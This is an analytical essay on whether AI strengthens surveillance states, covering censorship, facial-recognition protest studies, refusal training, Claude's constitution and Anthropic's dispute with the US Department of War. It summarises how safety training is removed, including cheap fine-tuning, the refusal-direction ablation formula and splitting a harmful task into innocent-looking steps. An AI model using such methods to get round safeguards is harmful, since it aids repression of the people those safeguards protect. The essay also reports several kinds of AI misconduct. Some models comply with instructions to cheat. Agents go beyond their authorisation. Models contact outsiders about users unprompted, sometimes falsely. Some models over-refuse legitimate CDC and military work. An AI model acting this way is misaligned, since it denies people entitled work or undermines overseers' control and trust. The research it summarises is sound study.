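A modern language model was probably trained on more uncensored Chinese text than the company's model was, since its data comes from many countries. But this may help less than it seems to. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China (Yang 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*), so most of the Chinese text available to any model comes from a censored internet.

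Law is hopeful that people can keep inventing ways of speaking that AI has never seen, but his opening example suggests that a new expression may not protect them for long. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese social media filled with talk of "150 years old" until the censors suppressed it. One man said that he sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, a messaging app, and it never arrived. Another user tried the phrase and it vanished too. The censors could have done this without a model that understood the joke, by adding the phrase to a simple list of banned words.

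Informers can also supply information that the software lacks. The fitter probably wouldn't have posted his complaint online, but he made it over a beer. China still has people who can listen to such conversations. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), mentions neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. Besides, when citizens keep quiet, the state has much less to censor. Poor data are likely to hurt the state mainly in a crisis, when many people suddenly start saying things they had kept to themselves.

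### Facial recognition and protest in China

Facial recognition seems to have helped the Chinese police suppress unrest, whatever mistakes it made. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

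They could not simply compare places that had a lot of this technology with places that had little, because local police bought more of it after unrest. Instead they used the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as rain and thunder affect whether they also protest in a given prefecture, the level of government below the province. The study asked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police had already built up more AI. Leaving out the adjustments for place, date and local conditions, the model is

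unrest = a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI)

with each quantity measured in standard deviations from its average. The estimate for a was 0.92 and for c it was −0.23. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI than average, the effect of the weather was therefore 0.69 instead of 0.92, a reduction of a quarter. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. Cameras without the software made no difference.

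Beraja and colleagues considered whether places that buy AI might simply have better local governments. They looked at AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, and found that it did not significantly weaken the effect of the weather. They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the recruits worked at desks. This is some evidence that the software was replacing officers on the street.

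The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it passes the usual 5 per cent level once the model allows for differences in population. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Their findings are also easier to reconcile with the sceptics' doubts than they first appear. Facial recognition identifies people whose pictures the police already have, while Anastasopoulos and Lian mainly doubt that AI can predict who will cause trouble. Besides, the study does not measure how often the software was right. If people stay at home because they believe the cameras recognise everyone, even an inaccurate system will reduce protest until enough of them see it fail.

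### Who bears the errors

In the invented example, the first program misses 100 organisers by chance, and it could just as easily have missed 100 bomb-makers. By the test used for human watchers, this is friction rather than a check on abuse. None of these errors involves a judgement like that of an informer who kept quiet about the fitter because he was harmless.

The 9,999 other people on the list get no benefit from the program's mistakes. If the police question everyone on the list, they will frighten thousands of people who have done nothing and still question the 900 organisers. The false alarms restrain the police only if the police run out of officers before they reach the organisers, and a second check that takes little effort makes that less likely.

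Correct matches can do just as much damage as false ones. More accurate software would have made things worse for protesters in Moscow. By 2022 police there had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after the metro's Sfera system identified them. Many past protesters also said that police arrested them shortly before big holidays, when no protest had begun.

False alarms did lead Amsterdam to stop a program, SlimmeCheck. The city let outsiders test it, and officials dismantled it after a series of audits for bias. The false alarms restrained officials only because auditors counted the people wrongly flagged and the city was willing to act on the count.

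## Whether AI systems refuse or report abuse

SlimmeCheck had no way to refuse to assess a welfare applicant, but a language model can refuse a request, and developers train most commercial models to refuse some. Premise 5 of the argument about AI watchers, that AI will not lie, leak or refuse, is therefore false if it is about all AI. It could still be true of the AI that a surveillance state would use, because the state can choose which model to use and modify it.

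### How a model learns to refuse

A model first learns to predict all kinds of text, including secret police reports. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people or other models prefer. If the preferred answer to a request for a poison recipe is a refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse that request and, less reliably, similar ones. Some developers also use written general principles in training, because they can't list every bad request in advance.

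Other barriers are outside the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. These are the model's training, software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to follow. A customer who ignores the policy has broken a contract, but the model may still do the work.

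The provider can also close a customer's account. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned users, probably in China, who were promoting a tool for monitoring social media for protests in Western countries. They had used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to debug code and write sales material. The model evidently helped with some of this until OpenAI's staff stopped it. The tool apparently ran on a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, so OpenAI could not switch it off.

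### How an owner can remove a refusal

Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can train it again, sometimes with very little effort. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, with ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of computing. They did this without the weights, using a retraining service that OpenAI sold.

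Andy Arditi and colleagues found a method in 2024 that needs no retraining. They gave 13 open models harmful and harmless requests and compared the models' average internal states, which are long lists of numbers. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, r, scaled to length 1. They then replaced each internal state x with

x − (r · x)r

which removes the part of x that points along r and leaves the rest alone. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little of their other ability. Developers may since have made refusals harder to remove, but a state with its own copy of a model can keep trying for as long as it likes.

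If a model refuses a request, an official may find it easier to use a different model or split up the task than to overcome the refusal. Suppose a model refuses to "identify disloyal workers in Leipzig". The official can ask it to transcribe a worker's telephone call, then to list the topics discussed, then to match a name to an address. Each request is ordinary office work, and a simple program can combine the answers. The model doesn't see the whole task, just as compartments in a security service keep staff from seeing the whole operation. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt tested a similar method in 2024, using a capable model for the difficult, innocent-looking parts of a harmful task and a weaker model that refused less for the rest. Together the models succeeded far more often than either did alone.

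### People and models told to cheat

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models respond to dishonest instructions. In one experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for reporting a series of die rolls, and earned more when the reported numbers were higher. Another 975 people carried out such instructions, and earned more if they complied. The researchers also gave the instructions to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a second experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income on a tax return, with 35 per cent of it going to the Red Cross.

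When instructed to cheat as much as possible, people complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time. The models complied about 60 per cent of the time in the tax experiment and about 95 per cent with the die. Llama complied least with the die, at 79 per cent, while the other three models reached 98 per cent.

Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced cheating somewhat. Adding a flat ban on misreporting die rolls to the user's instructions worked best. But someone has to write such a ban for each task, and a government that wants a list of its critics will not do so.

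These results support premise 5, though the human participants probably refused more readily than real watchers would. They were strangers working for small sums, and nobody could sack or imprison them for refusing. The Stasi selected its officers for loyalty and paid them well, and most of them obeyed. The models are also old by now, and newer ones may behave differently, though not necessarily better. GPT-4, an older model, responded to the warnings more readily than the others.

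The study also found that about 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent were honest when they had to write exact rules for a machine. Only about 15 per cent chose full honesty when they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". An official who would hesitate to write "flag everyone who complains about prices" might be comfortable raising a program's sensitivity.

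### Requests for political repression

*SocialHarmBench*, a set of 585 test requests published in 2025, covers 34 countries and seven subjects, including surveillance. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, did especially badly. When the researchers used techniques for getting round its safeguards, it complied with as many as 97 or 98 per cent of the requests about propaganda, political manipulation and the falsification of history. Those figures do not cover the surveillance requests.

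A test of this kind also makes refusal easier than it would be in actual use, because the test request usually reveals its purpose. The model that summarises tips for ICE gets a tip and an instruction to summarise it. The text may not show whether the agency will use the summary to find a trafficker or a student who went to a protest. A human analyst in the same office may guess the purpose from reading the news and talking to colleagues.

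### The "many hands"

On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution*, a description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document in training. One passage addresses Tokson's and Davidson's worry that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure needs, and to refuse to help.

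*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, describes this treatment of conscientious objection as the most striking part of the document. It quotes Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and the instruction that Claude should refuse "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

If the training works, Claude's refusal would be harder to bypass than a human's. When the Israeli lieutenant refused in 2003, the army could have asked another officer if it had had more time. A second copy of Claude would probably refuse too, so the whole job would stop. But one round of retraining can remove the refusal from every copy at once. The constitution can't prevent Anthropic from doing this, since it affects Claude only through training that Anthropic controls.

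The constitution also rules out quiet omissions, probably the most common form of resistance among human watchers. Anthropic wants Claude to object openly and forbids it to sabotage a task or secretly do it badly. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary of the document, says that "broadly safe" behaviour includes not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. The rule makes sense because nobody could trust a model that quietly falsified its work whenever it disapproved. But if a model refuses openly, a surveillance state learns immediately that it needs a different one.

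Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (web version) applies to the company's general-purpose models and acknowledges that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, one of Anthropic's specialised products, in March 2025. The department's usage policy was more permissive than the one for commercial customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

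In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

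Hegseth said mass domestic surveillance was already illegal, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026), which would mean Anthropic was holding out for a protection Americans already had. The company replied that the government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". If Anthropic is right about the law, a promise to act lawfully would permit much of what it feared.

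On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal designations followed in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law in that case dealt with adversaries who might sabotage or subvert military systems, and that Anthropic was not one. The government had undermined its own case, because one of Hegseth's under secretaries was still negotiating with Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed the designation and wrote that "we are very close here". But Lin did not question the department's right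 to buy its AI from someone else.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deceptive acts of subversion, not restrictions that a supplier enforces openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

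On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

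Anthropic risked a lot of business, but the protection it offered was narrow. Its surveillance limit covered only Americans, so it would not have protected the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 stored. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that other AI companies had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many vendors to choose from. The department allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which roughly indicates how long one company's refusal can delay a government that has alternatives.

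Hegseth also said that "unelected tech executives" should not control the armed forces. Rahul Sagar makes the same objection to leakers. It has some force where voters can replace the government, although Anthropic was declining to sell a service and had offered to help the department switch suppliers.

### What the company refused and what the model refused

Anthropic's limit on surveillance was a contract term that the company had no technical means of enforcing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the department's requests to Claude or shut down a model once the department had it. A safeguard in Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If an analyst had broken the limit by asking Claude Gov to profile thousands of Americans, only the model's training could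 have stopped the analyst.

In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. That was surely right, since the CDC has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. But the episode shows how a model's refusals can end when an official customer complains to the provider.

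PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan account, reports that the appeal record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. If so, these refusals probably obstructed work in general rather than checking abuse, since a model that refuses to read messages because they are violent would also refuse to read a murderer's.

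The appeals court treated trained refusals as part of the risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, as quoted by ETV Bharat, that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block authorised work. Anthropic had argued that it could not interfere with a model after delivery. The majority answered that the department would need new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes in training. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants military contracts has a commercial reason to train its models to refuse less.

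### Models that report wrongdoing

A model that refuses to help with an abuse ends its own part in it, but outsiders may never find out. In tests, some models have also tried to report wrongdoing. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often contacted the press or the police about serious wrongdoing when it had access to email or similar tools and instructions such as "act boldly". In one example, which used an invented company and drug trial, it found that the trial's results had been faked and wrote to American regulators.

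Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested this more systematically later that year, using staged misconduct and models from several developers. The rate of reporting varied widely between model families. It rose when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally, and fell when the model had a more complicated job, or more tools and a detailed workflow. A model inside a police system would have a detailed workflow and no encouragement to act morally.

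The case for letting models report abuse follows from premise 6. If a handful of loyal officials run a system that once employed thousands, a model may be the only other witness. It would have better access than almost any Stasi clerk, and it could copy the evidence in seconds. Getting the evidence out would be much harder, because the operator decides whether the model can send email. An editor who received the message would also have to determine whether it really came from a police computer.

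False alarms are a serious objection to letting AI systems report abuse. In October 2025 Anthropic published a test of 14 models, some of which tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets. If models handled 10 million office tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, they would make 100 false accusations a day. People could also exploit AI reporting by planting forged documents where a rival's AI system would find them, much as a dishonest informer could use a secret police force to ruin an enemy.

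A developer that lets a model act against its user's wishes for good reasons has to trust the model to judge which reasons are good. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once other options have run out. But it tells Claude to rule this out in practice for now, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

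In a surveillance state, a model's habit of reporting wrongdoing on its own initiative could do harm. What a model treats as wrongdoing depends on its training and instructions, and the obvious place to report a crime is the police. "Public disparagement" was a crime in East Germany, so a model that overheard the fitter there and contacted the authorities would have been acting as an informer.

### Disobedience without conscience

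In 2026 AI developers reported that some of their agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. These reports are evidence that AI systems do not always obey, but they do not show that a system would disobey to protect someone from abuse.

An AI agent told to read one suspect's email disobeys if it also reads his sister's, and this makes the surveillance worse. In its dispute with the department, Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. An agent that skips half the files would spare some people, but like a tired censor, it would do so without regard to who they are.

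A tester could look for something closer to conscience by giving a model the same instructions for two files that differ only in what the suspect has done. One describes a man who complains about the government over a beer, and the other a man who is building a bomb. A model that refuses both is merely obstructive. If it reliably refuses only the first, even when the request doesn't mention politics, it is doing what the kindest case officers did, though it has to do so openly. A government could use the same test to find and buy a model that refuses neither.
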